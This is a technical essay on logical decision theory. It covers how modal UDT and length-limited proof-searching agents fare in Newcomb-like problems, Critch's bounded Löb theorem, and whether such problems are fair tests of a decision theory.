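The agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. Unlike ordinary modal UDT, it has a proof that supports its choice. The opaque box is empty at every world from 2 on, so PA+2 already proves that it is empty, and PA+5 proves that two-boxing yields $1,000.

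In world 2, PA+1 is consistent but proves the false sentence "A2 implies $1,001,000". The next search uses PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Since that axiom holds in world 2, PA+2 doesn't exclude this world and still can't prove that the search in PA+1 failed. To prove that, the agent would need to know that the sentence is true if PA+1 proves it, and the consistency of PA+1 doesn't guarantee this.

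Escalating modal UDT does worse against a stronger predictor. If the predictor uses PA+100, or any system from PA+5 up, the agent one-boxes and gets $0. PA+5 can't prove that PA+100 is consistent. If PA+100 were inconsistent, the box would be full even when the agent two-boxes, so PA+5 doesn't prove that two-boxing brings $1,000. The agent then searches in PA+6, finds a proof that one-boxing brings $0, and one-boxes.

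### No fixed number of axioms is enough for the predictor

Any particular pair of these agents is predictable by some system in the sequence. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, note that for any two agents they define, some PA+n settles what they do to each other. Patrick LaVictoire conjectured something stronger for escalating modal UDT. Take a number m greater than the number of searches the agent makes, and a universe that is a simple function of two things: the agent's action, and which actions PA+m proves the agent takes. The conjecture was that:

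- the predictor is correct, meaning that if the agent takes an action, PA+m proves that it does; and
- the agent takes the action that is best on the assumption that the predictor is correct.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts with two small universes. Each has two actions, α and β, and three payouts, 10, 5 and 0. The agent tries α first. This universe refutes the claim about the predictor:

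```
universe():
    if agent() = α:
        if PA+100 proves "agent() = β":  return 10
        otherwise:                       return 0
    otherwise:                           return 5
```

The agent first searches for a proof that α implies 10. If it found one, it would take α and get 10, since PA is sound. That would require PA+100 to have proved that the agent takes β, which is impossible because PA+100 is also sound. The searches for "β implies 10" and "α implies 5" also fail. "β implies 5" follows from the universe's code, so the agent takes β and gets 5.

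PA+100 can't prove this because its axioms don't rule out that PA+100 is itself inconsistent. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including "agent() = β", and PA could prove that it does. PA would then prove that α leads to 10, and the agent would take α. So the axioms of PA+100 are compatible with the agent taking α.

In the chain of worlds, the agent takes α at worlds 0 to 101 and β from world 102 on. PA+102 can therefore predict the agent, but replacing 100 by 102 in the universe's code produces a problem in which it can't. The same universes are also counterexamples for ordinary modal UDT, so no system PA+m can predict either agent in every problem.

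The universe that refutes the claim about the agent's choice has the payouts 10 and 0 the other way round:

```
universe():
    if agent() = α:
        if PA+100 proves "agent() = β":  return 0
        otherwise:                       return 10
    otherwise:                           return 5
```

If the predictor is correct, α pays 10 and β pays 5, and a program that always takes α gets 10. Escalating modal UDT looks for a proof of "α implies 10" in PA. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove that the agent takes β, and α would then pay 0. PA can't rule this out, so the search fails. The agent later proves that β leads to 5 and takes β, as PA+100 correctly predicts.

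The gap between the two systems matters in this universe. An ordinary modal UDT agent that runs all its searches in PA+101 can prove that α leads to 10, because PA+101 proves that PA+100 is consistent. Escalating modal UDT searches for a proof of "α implies 10" only once, in its weakest system.

### An agent that can prove the predictor accurate

The systems in the sequence PA+n differ only in how much consistency they assume. Set theory, ZFC, goes further and proves that PA is sound. In 2015 LaVictoire, in his post on agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor, combined this with a limit on the agent's computing power. His predictor is the two-sided one, which searches PA for a proof of either action. The agent looks only at ZFC proofs up to a fixed length:

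```
agent():
    for each payout u, from best to worst:
        for every ZFC proof up to the length limit:
            if it proves "agent() = a implies universe() = u", return a
    return two-box
```

The agent has stronger axioms than the predictor, and the predictor has more computing power than the agent.

Lemma. Suppose a program always returns "one-box" or "two-box", and ZFC has a proof of length about log N that the program halts within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about log N that A1 ↔ □A1.

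The two directions have separate proofs:

- □A1 → A1. ZFC can construct the natural numbers as a set, check that PA's axioms are true of them, and check that PA's rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. So whatever PA proves is true, and this holds in particular for A1.
- A1 → □A1. If the program one-boxes, it does so within N steps. A record of those steps exists, and PA can check it. ZFC doesn't have to write the record out. It only has to prove that there is one, and for this it needs little more than the digits of N, of which there are about log N.

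The lemma lets the agent work out both payouts. If it one-boxes, PA proves that it does. Since PA is sound, it has no proof of two-boxing for the predictor to find first, so the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the agent two-boxes, PA doesn't prove that it one-boxes, so the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. To the agent, the problem now looks like Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor.

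Assume the length limit is large enough for these proofs. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a better payout. Suppose it found a proof that two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and so two-boxed. Because the agent's run is finite, ZFC would prove that it two-boxes and hence that it gets $1,001,000. But ZFC also proves that two-boxing brings $1,000, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The same reasoning excludes proofs that one-boxing brings $1,001,000 or that two-boxing brings $1,000,000. The agent therefore finds the proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and one-boxes. Since its run is finite, PA proves that it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

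LaVictoire calls this case "agent trusts predictor", where the trust is the implication □A1→A1. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this implication only if it proves A1. PA does prove A1 here, but the proof records the agent's entire search and is far too long for the agent to find in that search. ZFC has a short proof of □A1→A1 because it proves the soundness of PA in general, which doesn't require computing what the agent does.

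The implication A1→□A1 depends on the agent's limited computing power, because PA can confirm that a finite search failed but can't always confirm that an unlimited one did. Modal UDT's searches are unlimited, so it lacks this implication against a PA predictor.

How much the agent needs to trust PA depends on the predictor. Suppose the predictor looks only for proofs of one-boxing, so that F ↔ □A1. Then "A1 implies $1,000,000" follows from A1→□A1 alone, which has a short proof in PA. An agent that searches PA proofs up to a large enough limit finds the proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, and one-boxes. It can't find a proof that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, because the agent would then two-box, and the predictor would have proved a falsehood. So an agent with the same axioms as this predictor can win the million if its searches are finite.

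### The same two systems, swapped

In LaVictoire's other case, the agent and predictor swap proof methods. The predictor now searches in ZFC, up to a length limit, for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. The agent is modal UDT, which searches for proofs in PA and two-boxes by default. LaVictoire calls this case "agent simulates predictor", after a problem that Gary Drescher proposed and Slepnev wrote up in 2011.

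The predictor is now the program with a finite run, so the lemma applies to it. If it fills the box, PA can check its run and prove F. If it leaves the box empty, PA can prove ¬F. The agent therefore knows what is in the box before it chooses:

- If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing brings $1,001,000. It has no proof that one-boxing does, because the agent would then one-box and PA would have proved a falsehood. So the agent two-boxes.
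- If the box is empty, PA proves that two-boxing brings $1,000. The agent's implicit chicken rule excludes proofs of any higher payout, so it two-boxes.

ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it can also prove in a few lines that the agent two-boxes. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

A commenter on the post questions whether the agent is making a mistake. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no assurance that the predictor's reasoning is reliable and is arguably right to two-box. The commenter still sees a reason to worry, because PA proves that one-boxing brings $0 and doesn't prove that it brings $1,000,000. If PA proved both, we could dismiss the proofs as spurious, and if it proved neither, the agent would at least have no misleading proof about one-boxing.

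An agent that trusted ZFC would also two-box, so distrust doesn't explain the two-boxing. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in ZFC plus an axiom that everything ZFC proves about arithmetic is true, and that this system is sound. The agent can still check the predictor's run. If the box were full, the agent would prove that two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and would two-box, so a sound predictor can't have proved that the agent one-boxes. The box is therefore empty, the agent knows it, and it two-boxes for $1,000. The agent does badly because it can work out what is in the box independently of its own choice.

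### A predictor that knows which searches fail

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives a version of LaVictoire's cases without length limits, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. In this version, a program that uses PA+Π₁ takes the place of the one with more computing power. PA+Π₁ is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. "PA is consistent" is an example, since it means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. No ordinary program can list these axioms, and even a program with a halting oracle can't always decide what follows from them. The program that uses PA+Π₁ therefore has a second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use a halting oracle.

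"PA has no proof of φ" is also a Π₁ statement, so PA+Π₁ has an axiom for every failed proof search. For this reason, *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests PA+Π₁ as a system that can always predict modal UDT.

The new lemma covers any φ built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not". For such a φ, ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves it. If PA+Π₁ proves φ, then φ is true, because ZFC can prove that all the axioms of PA+Π₁ are true. Conversely, suppose φ is true. φ is equivalent to a disjunction of conjunctions, where each conjunct is a Π₁ statement or the negation of one, so at least one of these conjunctions is true. Its Π₁ statements are axioms of PA+Π₁. Each negation means that some number lacks a checkable property, which PA can prove by exhibiting the number.

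Modal UDT's action depends only on which of its searches succeed, so the lemma applies to it. If modal UDT searches in ZFC and the predictor searches in PA+Π₁, the agent can prove that the predictor is accurate, so it one-boxes and gets the million. If the agent searches in PA+Π₁ and the predictor in ZFC, PA+Π₁ proves either that the predictor fills the box or that it doesn't. The agent then two-boxes regardless of what is in the box. ZFC proves that the agent two-boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

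Modal UDT doesn't need ZFC to one-box against a PA+Π₁ predictor that looks only for proofs of one-boxing. Suppose the agent searches in PA and tries one-boxing first. Its two searches for a proof that an action brings $1,001,000 fail for the same reasons as against the PA predictor. But PA proves "A1 implies $1,000,000", because it proves the part of the lemma that says A1 implies there is a proof of A1 in PA+Π₁, and the predictor fills the box if there is such a proof.

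Modal UDT therefore one-boxes. PA+Π₁ proves this, because its axioms include the statements that the first two searches fail, so the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent's axioms are the same as when it fell back on its default action against the PA predictor, and only the predictor has changed.

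## When proofs may only be so long

A program without a halting oracle has to stop searching at some point, and the simplest rule is to stop at a fixed proof length. Agent L and the predictor then become ordinary programs that always halt:

```
L(k):
    if a PA proof of at most k characters shows "the box is full":  return one-box
    otherwise:                                                     return two-box

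predictor(n):
    if a PA proof of at most n characters shows "L one-boxes":  opaque = 1,000,000
    otherwise:                                                 opaque = 0
```

If both limits are 10, no relevant proof fits, so both searches fail and L two-boxes for $1,000. With limits of a billion, it again seems that neither search can succeed before the other, so both would run out. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asks the same question about two FairBots. Dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had tried it without hints, and all of them, including Critch, got it wrong at first.

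### Löb's theorem with a length limit

□[k]φ means that PA has a proof of φ with at most k characters. Critch counts characters rather than lines because a single line can be arbitrarily long.

The parametric bounded Löb theorem applies to any statement p(k) about a number k and any computable function f that grows fast enough. If PA proves "□[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for every k", then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves "p(k) for every k above k̂".

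The proof system must be able to express every computable function, represent the number k in about log k characters, and let proofs introduce abbreviations. Textbook PA fails the second requirement because it represents 5 as five successor symbols in front of a 0, so Critch adds binary numerals.

How fast f has to grow depends on the length of the proof PA needs in order to verify another proof. If φ has a proof of length k, PA can prove that such a proof exists, and E(k) is an upper bound on the length of this second proof. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every multiple of E(c·log k). Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed prover. In that case, f(k) = k and f(k) = √k both grow fast enough, but f(k) = 100·log k doesn't.

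The proof resembles the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem, except that it also tracks proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that f grows faster than E(g(k)).

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of length g(k). PA can confirm this with a proof of length E(g(k)).
3. Together with line 1, these two proofs give a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k) if k is large.
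4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows. So for large k, □[g(k)]ψ(k) implies p(k), which is what ψ(k) states.
5. Lines 1 to 4 are a single proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Applying it to one particular k adds about log k characters, mostly to write k down. For large k, the result fits within g(k).
6. So □[g(k)]ψ(k) holds, and line 4 gives p(k).

The threshold k̂ is the point from which k is large enough for all of these lines. The theorem needs a threshold because its assumption can hold for every k while p(k) fails for small ones. When k is 10, for example, no relevant proof fits in ten characters, so □[k]p(k) is false, which makes □[k]p(k) → p(k) true even if p(k) is false.

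### The length-limited one-boxer

Suppose L and the predictor have the same limit k, and let p(k) be "L one-boxes and the box is full".

1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters.
2. A few more lines turn it into a proof that the box is full, and a few others turn it into a proof that L one-boxes. If k is large, each of these proofs has at most k characters.
3. L finds the first proof and one-boxes. The predictor finds the second and fills the box. So p(k) is true.
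4. PA can carry out lines 1 to 3 for all large k at once, so it proves □[k/2]p(k) → p(k) for all large k. Critch notes that this is enough for the theorem, since one can set f(k) to 0 for smaller k.
5. By the theorem, p(k) holds for every k above some threshold, and L gets the million.

Line 1 allows only k/2 characters to leave room for the extra lines. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the same allowance for an agent that cooperates if it finds a short proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is agent M's rule with cooperation in place of one-boxing. They prove that for large k this agent cooperates with a length-limited FairBot. FairBot follows the predictor's rule, so M also gets the million.

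M's earlier derivation, which didn't use Löb's theorem, now requires the predictor to have a higher proof-length limit than M. In that derivation, the predictor establishes that M one-boxes by verifying the proof M found. Verifying a proof of k characters may take E(k) characters, which can be more than k. If the limits are equal, M's success depends on the bounded Löb theorem.

L's argument doesn't require the two limits to be equal. Any proof about the two programs has to include both limits, so the smaller limit must exceed a fixed multiple of the number of characters needed to write both, plus a fixed overhead (assuming E(k) is proportional to k). A trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write, so if the predictor's limit is a trillion, L's can be far smaller. But if L's limit is a trillion and the predictor's is 30, even the sentence "L one-boxes" is too long for the predictor, because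 that sentence includes the 40 digits of L's limit.

Critch avoids this comparison by adding to each agent's limit an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If E(k) is proportional to k, an allowance of seven times the square of that length is enough. Suppose two agents with this allowance each cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates. They then share a threshold, and they cooperate whenever both limits exceed it.

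### The theorem as restated in 2026

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) restates the theorem for a specific extension of PA, with f(k) = k, and verifies it in Lean. If the system proves □[k]φ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number, then φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some threshold. Critch concludes that one proof covers all large k, whereas this version ensures that a search with limit k can find a proof of φ(k) when k is large, which is what L and the predictor need.

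The 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues relies on four assumptions about the proof system. Two of them, that the system can express computable functions and that it can write numbers briefly, hold by construction in the system Duclaux and colleagues built. Their proof doesn't use the third, which allows abbreviations. The fourth says that E(k) is proportional to k. They instead prove a weaker bound, that E(k) is at most a degree-16 polynomial in k. Proving this takes 96,000 of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines.

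A polynomial E is good enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k. Critch's 2016 theorem already covered this case, since it holds for any E that f outgrows in the required way. The 2022 version introduced the assumption that E(k) is proportional to k.

With the weaker bound, we know less about how high the limits must be. If we ignore constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The actual threshold may be much lower, but neither Critch nor Duclaux and colleagues calculate it.

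### The cost of certifying a failed search

Unlike L and M, which one-box when a search succeeds, some agents one-box because a search has failed, and the bounded Löb theorem doesn't cover them. One example is a contrarian player that searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it one-boxes. If it finds such a proof, it two-boxes, and otherwise it one-boxes. If PA is sound, the search fails and the contrarian one-boxes. Since the run is finite, PA can prove that the contrarian one-boxes, but only with a proof of more than k characters. A predictor therefore leaves the box empty if its limit is k or less, and fills it if its limit is high enough.

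Duclaux and colleagues use a program like this to show that a proof that a search failed can have to be longer than the search allowed. How much longer is an open question, which they connect to the length of the shortest proof that the system cannot derive a contradiction in n characters or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least nᵋ characters for some ε above 0, but nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. PrudentBot got around the unbounded form of this problem by searching in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in the bounded form, one can only raise the limit on proof length.

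An agent that compares payouts one-boxes only after failing to find a better payout for two-boxing. To predict it, the predictor may have to certify that failure, which is hard if the agent searches much further than the predictor does.

### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher posed the original "Agent simulates predictor" problem in April 2010, distilling it from Prisoner's Dilemma examples by Wei Dai and others. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, not on a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent uses UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

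Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) formalized this with two proof limits. The agent is his 2010 program, which searches proofs of at most M characters, records every payout it can prove for each action, and takes the action with the largest payout. The predictor has a much smaller limit, N. The simplest version of the predictor is the length-limited one above, which searches for a proof that this agent one-boxes.

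The limit M has to be large enough for a complete record of the predictor's run. The number of strings with at most N characters grows exponentially with N, so M must be exponentially larger than N. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The agent goes through the predictor's run and proves what X is.
2. It therefore records a payout of X for one-boxing and X + $1,000 for two-boxing.
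3. The agent would one-box only if it had also recorded a payout above X for one-boxing. A sound system can't prove two payouts for an action the agent takes, so the agent two-boxes.
4. If the predictor's system is sound, it has no proof that the agent one-boxes. So X is $0, and the agent gets $1,000.

Slepnev's own predictor looks for proofs of either action and has the extra axiom that the agent's system is consistent. With this axiom it can follow the first three steps without knowing X and prove that the agent two-boxes. One reader of the post called the axiom an unfair "epistemic advantage" and argued that the predictor would find no proof without it. Another objected that the problem doesn't specify what happens in that case. If the predictor then leaves the box empty, as the simplest form of predictor does, the agent gets $1,000 with or without the axiom.

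If we reduce the agent's limit from M to a much smaller number K, the predictor can follow the agent's run instead. When N is large enough, there is a short proof that if the agent one-boxes, the predictor will find a record of the agent's run and fill the box. The agent therefore one-boxes, for the same reasons as the agent with finite searches did against a PA predictor with no length limit.

Suppose, for example, that proofs use 100 symbols, that N is 10^(10⁷), and that the short proof about the record fits in a million characters:

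| Agent's limit | Which program can follow the other's run | Agent's action | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | The predictor can follow the agent's | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| 10^(10^(10⁸)) | The agent can follow the predictor's | two-box | $1,000 |

The numbers have to be this large because the agent tries every string. An agent with a limit of a million characters tries about 10^(2,000,000) strings. The record is longer still, because it may have to include the contents of memory at each step, according to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. If N were only a trillion, an agent whose record grows with the square of its running time could run for about a million steps, which is enough to try all strings of three characters. A search that tried promising proofs first would do better, and Critch and colleagues observe that the order of the search makes no difference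 to their results.

Greater proving power doesn't harm L in the same way. If L searches proofs of up to M characters, it too can go through the predictor's run and prove what is in the box, but a proof that the box is full makes L one-box. The bounded Löb argument therefore still works, provided N is large and M has a short definition. Slepnev's agent two-boxes because it uses a proof of what is in the box to compare payouts.

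### Proofs that mention their own length

A reader of *Example decision theory problem* asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N characters brings only $1,000. Slepnev's agent can't use such a proof, because it records one payout for one-boxing and one for two-boxing, without separate payouts for one-boxing after a short search and after a long one.

Another reader suggested letting a proof use its own length as a premise. The agent could then prove that acting on a long proof brings $1,000 or nothing and that acting on a certain short proof brings $1,000,000. It would then act on the short one. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory to do this automatically, but that his formalization didn't. The suggestion also requires the agent to know how long it will run, which depends on when it finds its proof.

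### The diagonal method

Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. His *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) develops this idea. The agent must avoid learning what is in the box independently of its own choice, and a variant of the chicken rule can prevent this.

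The agent first searches proofs up to a modest length. If it finds a proof that the box is full, it two-boxes, and if it finds a proof that the box is empty, it one-boxes. Either action would make the predictor wrong, so if the predictor is accurate about agents that stop this early, no such proofs exist. The agent then looks for a short proof that the box is full if it one-boxes, and one-boxes when it finds one. The agent could simulate the predictor, but it acts before doing so.

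This approach can win the million, but someone has to choose the length of the first search in advance. If that search is too short, the agent may later find a proof of what is in the box while it is still looking for the payout of one-boxing. If it is too long, the predictor can no longer follow the agent's run.

*A model of UDT without proof limits* describes an agent that sets this length itself. It searches until it has proved a payout for each action. L is the length of the longest proof it needed. The agent then applies the chicken rule to all proofs shorter than f(L), where f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L. If no proof triggers the rule, it takes the action with the best payout. A commenter on the post says that f(L) = L + 1 would be enough to stop misleading payouts that depend on first proving that the agent won't take an action. A faster-growing f ensures that any such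 proof is far longer than the proofs the agent acts on.

### The limited predictor problem

In the limited predictor problem, a variant from 2012, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps instead of searching for proofs, and assumes that the agent two-boxes if it hasn't finished by then. Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle solves this problem for large enough N. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent's run is short, and the agent can prove that it is.

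Without an oracle, the agent fails if N is a large random number. Suppose N has a thousand random binary digits. The predictor's code contains N, so any proof about the problem needs about a thousand bits just to state the problem. Searching all proofs of that length takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is about as large as N, and the full proof is longer still. The simulation therefore runs out of time before the agent finds a proof, and the box stays empty.

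An adapted version of the agent without proof limits succeeds if N is large but has a short definition. Each implication it looks for has an extra premise about the agent's running time, which is calculated from the length of the proof itself. This follows the suggestion about proofs that mention their own length. If the agent's second search covers proofs up to 10^L characters, its running time is doubly exponential in L. The agent therefore wins the million if the predictor's code defines N with a triple exponential or something more compact.

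The solution relies on the predictor simulating the agent. The payout then depends only on the agent's action and running time, and finishing sooner never lowers it. Against a predictor that searches for proofs, the agent would also need to establish the payout for two-boxing, so it would have to rule out that the predictor has proved that the agent one-boxes. The obvious way is to prove that the predictor's system has no proof of a contradiction up to about N characters long. Friedman and Pudlák showed that such a proof in that same system needs at least Nᵋ characters, which is too long for an agent that has to finish well before N. An agent with stronger axioms can have a short proof, as in LaVictoire's example of an agent that trusts its predictor. An agent can also avoid needing this proof by searching payouts from highest to lowest and stopping once it finds that one-boxing brings the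 million.

### Choosing a policy early

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) separates choosing a policy from carrying it out. Demski's agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. The agent runs the inductor briefly, then chooses a policy for using the results of a longer run.

In "Agent simulates predictor", the agent doesn't know at the early stage what the predictor will do, but it can expect the predictor's output to depend on which policy the agent picks. One possible policy is to one-box whatever later calculations reveal about the box. If the predictor can work out that the agent has this policy, it fills the box. The agent can then simulate the predictor and prove that the box is full, but it still one-boxes.

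For an agent that searches for proofs, the early stage could be a short search that chooses between one-boxing now, two-boxing now and searching further. To stop at the right moment, the agent has to prove that it is still early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, and that it soon won't be. Both proofs have to fit within the short search. Fixing the length of the early stage in advance would not suit every problem, because a cutoff that wins the million in Newcomb's problem would force the agent to guess in a problem that pays for factoring a large number, where it does better to keep calculating.

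## Whether the problem is a fair test of the agent

Modal UDT fails to win the million from a proof-searching predictor, while a program that one-boxes without any reasoning wins it. This counts against modal UDT only if the problem is a fair test, since one can make any agent fail by inventing a problem that pays everyone else. A problem is usually considered fair if it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they decide. In November 2014, Fallenstein expressed this standard as a formula of provability logic.

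### Extensional problems

In provability logic, a decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, with a slot for the agent's action. Write P(A) for the outcome when agent A is in the slot. The problem is extensional if every two agents A and B satisfy

(A ↔ B) → (P(A) ↔ P(B))

In words, agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves this formula with A and B left as variables.

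Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor is provably extensional. Since F ↔ A1, we can write all four payouts using only A1, A2, "and" and "not". If B1 has the same truth value as A1, swapping one for the other doesn't change the payout, and GL proves this because it is a tautology. The same is true of any problem in which the universe runs the agent but doesn't reason about it.

With a proof-searching predictor, the box is full if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes (F ↔ □A1). Because A1 occurs inside a □, the payoff depends on whether PA proves that the agent one-boxes, not only on whether it does, so the problem is not extensional. For example, a program with one-boxing built in always one-boxes, and the trusting player one-boxes unless PA proves that the box is empty. Both one-box, but PA proves this only about the first, so the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets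 $0.

Most differences between players still don't affect what this predictor puts in the box. If PA proves that two players make the same choice, they find the same amount in the box, however different their code is. Since □A1 ↔ A1 is true of every ordinary program that halts, the payout for those programs depends only on what they do. Two players can take the same action and get different payouts only if at least one of them uses a halting oracle, as modal UDT does. If the predictor has a limit on proof length, it may also leave the box empty for an ordinary program that one-boxes, because the proof of that choice may be too long.

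### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ. In such a problem, each action leads to the same outcome whichever agent takes it, so φ can list the outcome of each action. The agent can then prove what outcome the best action leads to. Since PA plus φ is sound, the agent never acts on a proof that an action leads to a better outcome than that.

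This comes close to giving the agent the answer. Paul Christiano suggested the version with a rival decision theory, in which the axioms only have to settle what the rival does and gets. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves it as follows:

1. Suppose PA+n proves that the rival takes action a and gets outcome u.
2. Since the problem is provably extensional, PA+n proves that any agent that takes a gets u.
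3. So PA+n proves "if modal UDT takes a, it gets u".
4. Modal UDT finds this proof, unless it has already found a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good.
5. PA+n is sound, so the implication that modal UDT acts on is true, and it gets u or better.

A large enough n always exists because the sentences about the rival have no variables. The comments on the post first call this an unpublished folk theorem, then note that it appears in the work of the logician George Boolos. They add that the optimality result should also hold for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

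The argument fails at step 2 for a proof-searching predictor. A program with one-boxing built in gets the million, but extending that result to modal UDT would require PA+n to prove A1→□A1 for modal UDT, which it doesn't do for any n.

### Problems built to defeat one theory

In the optimality theorem, the axioms are chosen after the problem is fixed. No single choice of axioms works for every extensional problem, for a reason that the LessWrong user drnickbone described in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). Timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

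In drnickbone's first problem, a predictor called Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem and filled the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxed. A player who uses TDT reasons that its choice will match the simulation's, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A player who uses causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The payout depends only on which boxes the player takes.

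Randomizing doesn't solve the difficulty. In the second problem there are ten boxes, and Omega puts $1,000,000 in the one that a TDT agent is least likely to choose, or the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. A TDT agent can do no better than choose each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of winning. This creates a tie that puts the money in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take that box.

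Fallenstein showed how to build such an "evil" problem for any modal decision theory T:

```
universe():
    if agent() = the action T takes in this problem:  return 0
    otherwise:                                        return 10
```

The problem refers to itself, but the fixed-point theorem provides a sentence that describes what T does in it. That sentence doesn't depend on which agent is playing, and the player's action appears only outside any □. The problem is therefore provably extensional, and T always gets 0.

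For example, let T be modal UDT with two actions, searching for proofs in PA and trying action 1 first. PA proves that T gets 0 whichever action it takes, so PA can prove that an action leads to a payout of 10 only if it proves that T doesn't take that action. T's formula is the same as against the simulating predictor, so T takes action 1 at every world except world 1. Modal UDT searching in PA+2 can prove that T takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets 10, as the theorem implies. But this agent gets 0 in the evil problem built for it.

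Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a version that doesn't involve predicting the player. The player must choose between a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and can't take both. The opaque box is empty if decision theory X permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. If X recommends only one of the boxes, its followers get $1,000 less than anyone who takes the other box. Setting this up requires knowing only what X recommends, not which theory the player uses.

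Extensionality therefore isn't enough for fairness if a fair problem is one in which the best decision theory should do at least as well as any other. Christiano objected that the rival that beats T on an evil problem has a computational advantage, since it must work out what T does before it acts. T could do just as well if it were given the rival's choice. The strengthened theorem gives modal UDT this information by requiring modal UDT's axioms to settle what the rival chooses.

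A variant in the comments on drnickbone's post removes the difference in information. Omega flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal one, so neither kind of player knows that it isn't in the simulation. TDT players one-box and average $500,000, while causal players two-box and average $1,000 more, although both would get only $1,000 if TDT players also two-boxed. The best a TDT player can do is therefore less than the best any player can do.

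### Fair in fact, but not provably

Fallenstein also found a problem in which modal UDT does badly even though the payout depends only on the action. The agent gets 5 for action β. For action α it gets 10, or 0 if PA proves that it takes β. This is the second universe used against LaVictoire's conjecture, with PA in place of PA+100.

If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent takes β when the agent takes α, so α brings 10 to everyone who takes it. But modal UDT searching in PA, and trying α first, behaves as follows:

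| World | First successful search | Action | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | α implies 10 | α | 0 |
| 1 | β implies 10 | β | 5 |
| 2 and above | β implies 5 | β | 5 |

The agent takes α only at world 0, where PA proves everything and the penalty applies. PA therefore proves that this agent gets 0 if it takes α, and the agent settles for 5.

The optimality theorem doesn't apply, because the problem isn't provably extensional. Fallenstein suspected this but hadn't checked it. Comparing two programs confirms it. The first has α built in, and the second takes α if and only if PA is consistent. Both take α at world 1, but the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. The second gets 0 because it took β at world 0, which makes it provable at world 1 that the second program takes β. PA doesn't exclude world 1, so PA can't prove that agents that take the same action get the same payout.

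Stronger axioms help here, as they did in the PA+100 version. If the universe uses PA+p and the agent uses PA+k, the agent gets 10 when k is greater than p and 5 otherwise. So for every k there is a version of the problem in which the agent does badly, but an agent using PA+(k+1) solves that version. Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor is harder for modal UDT, because no k is large enough to solve it.

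### Rewards for a provable disposition

LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff found a limit that applies to every modal decision theory. Their example uses two universes, each with a good outcome and a bad one. The first gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes α, and the second if and only if PA proves that it takes β. A program hard-coded to take α gets the good outcome in the first universe, and one hard-coded to take β gets it in the second, but no modal decision theory gets it in both.

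An agent using a modal decision theory chooses its action based only on what is provable about its problem. At world 0, everything is provable about every problem, so the agent takes the same action in both universes. If that action is α, PA can't prove that the agent takes β in the second universe, and if it is β, PA can't prove that the agent takes α in the first.

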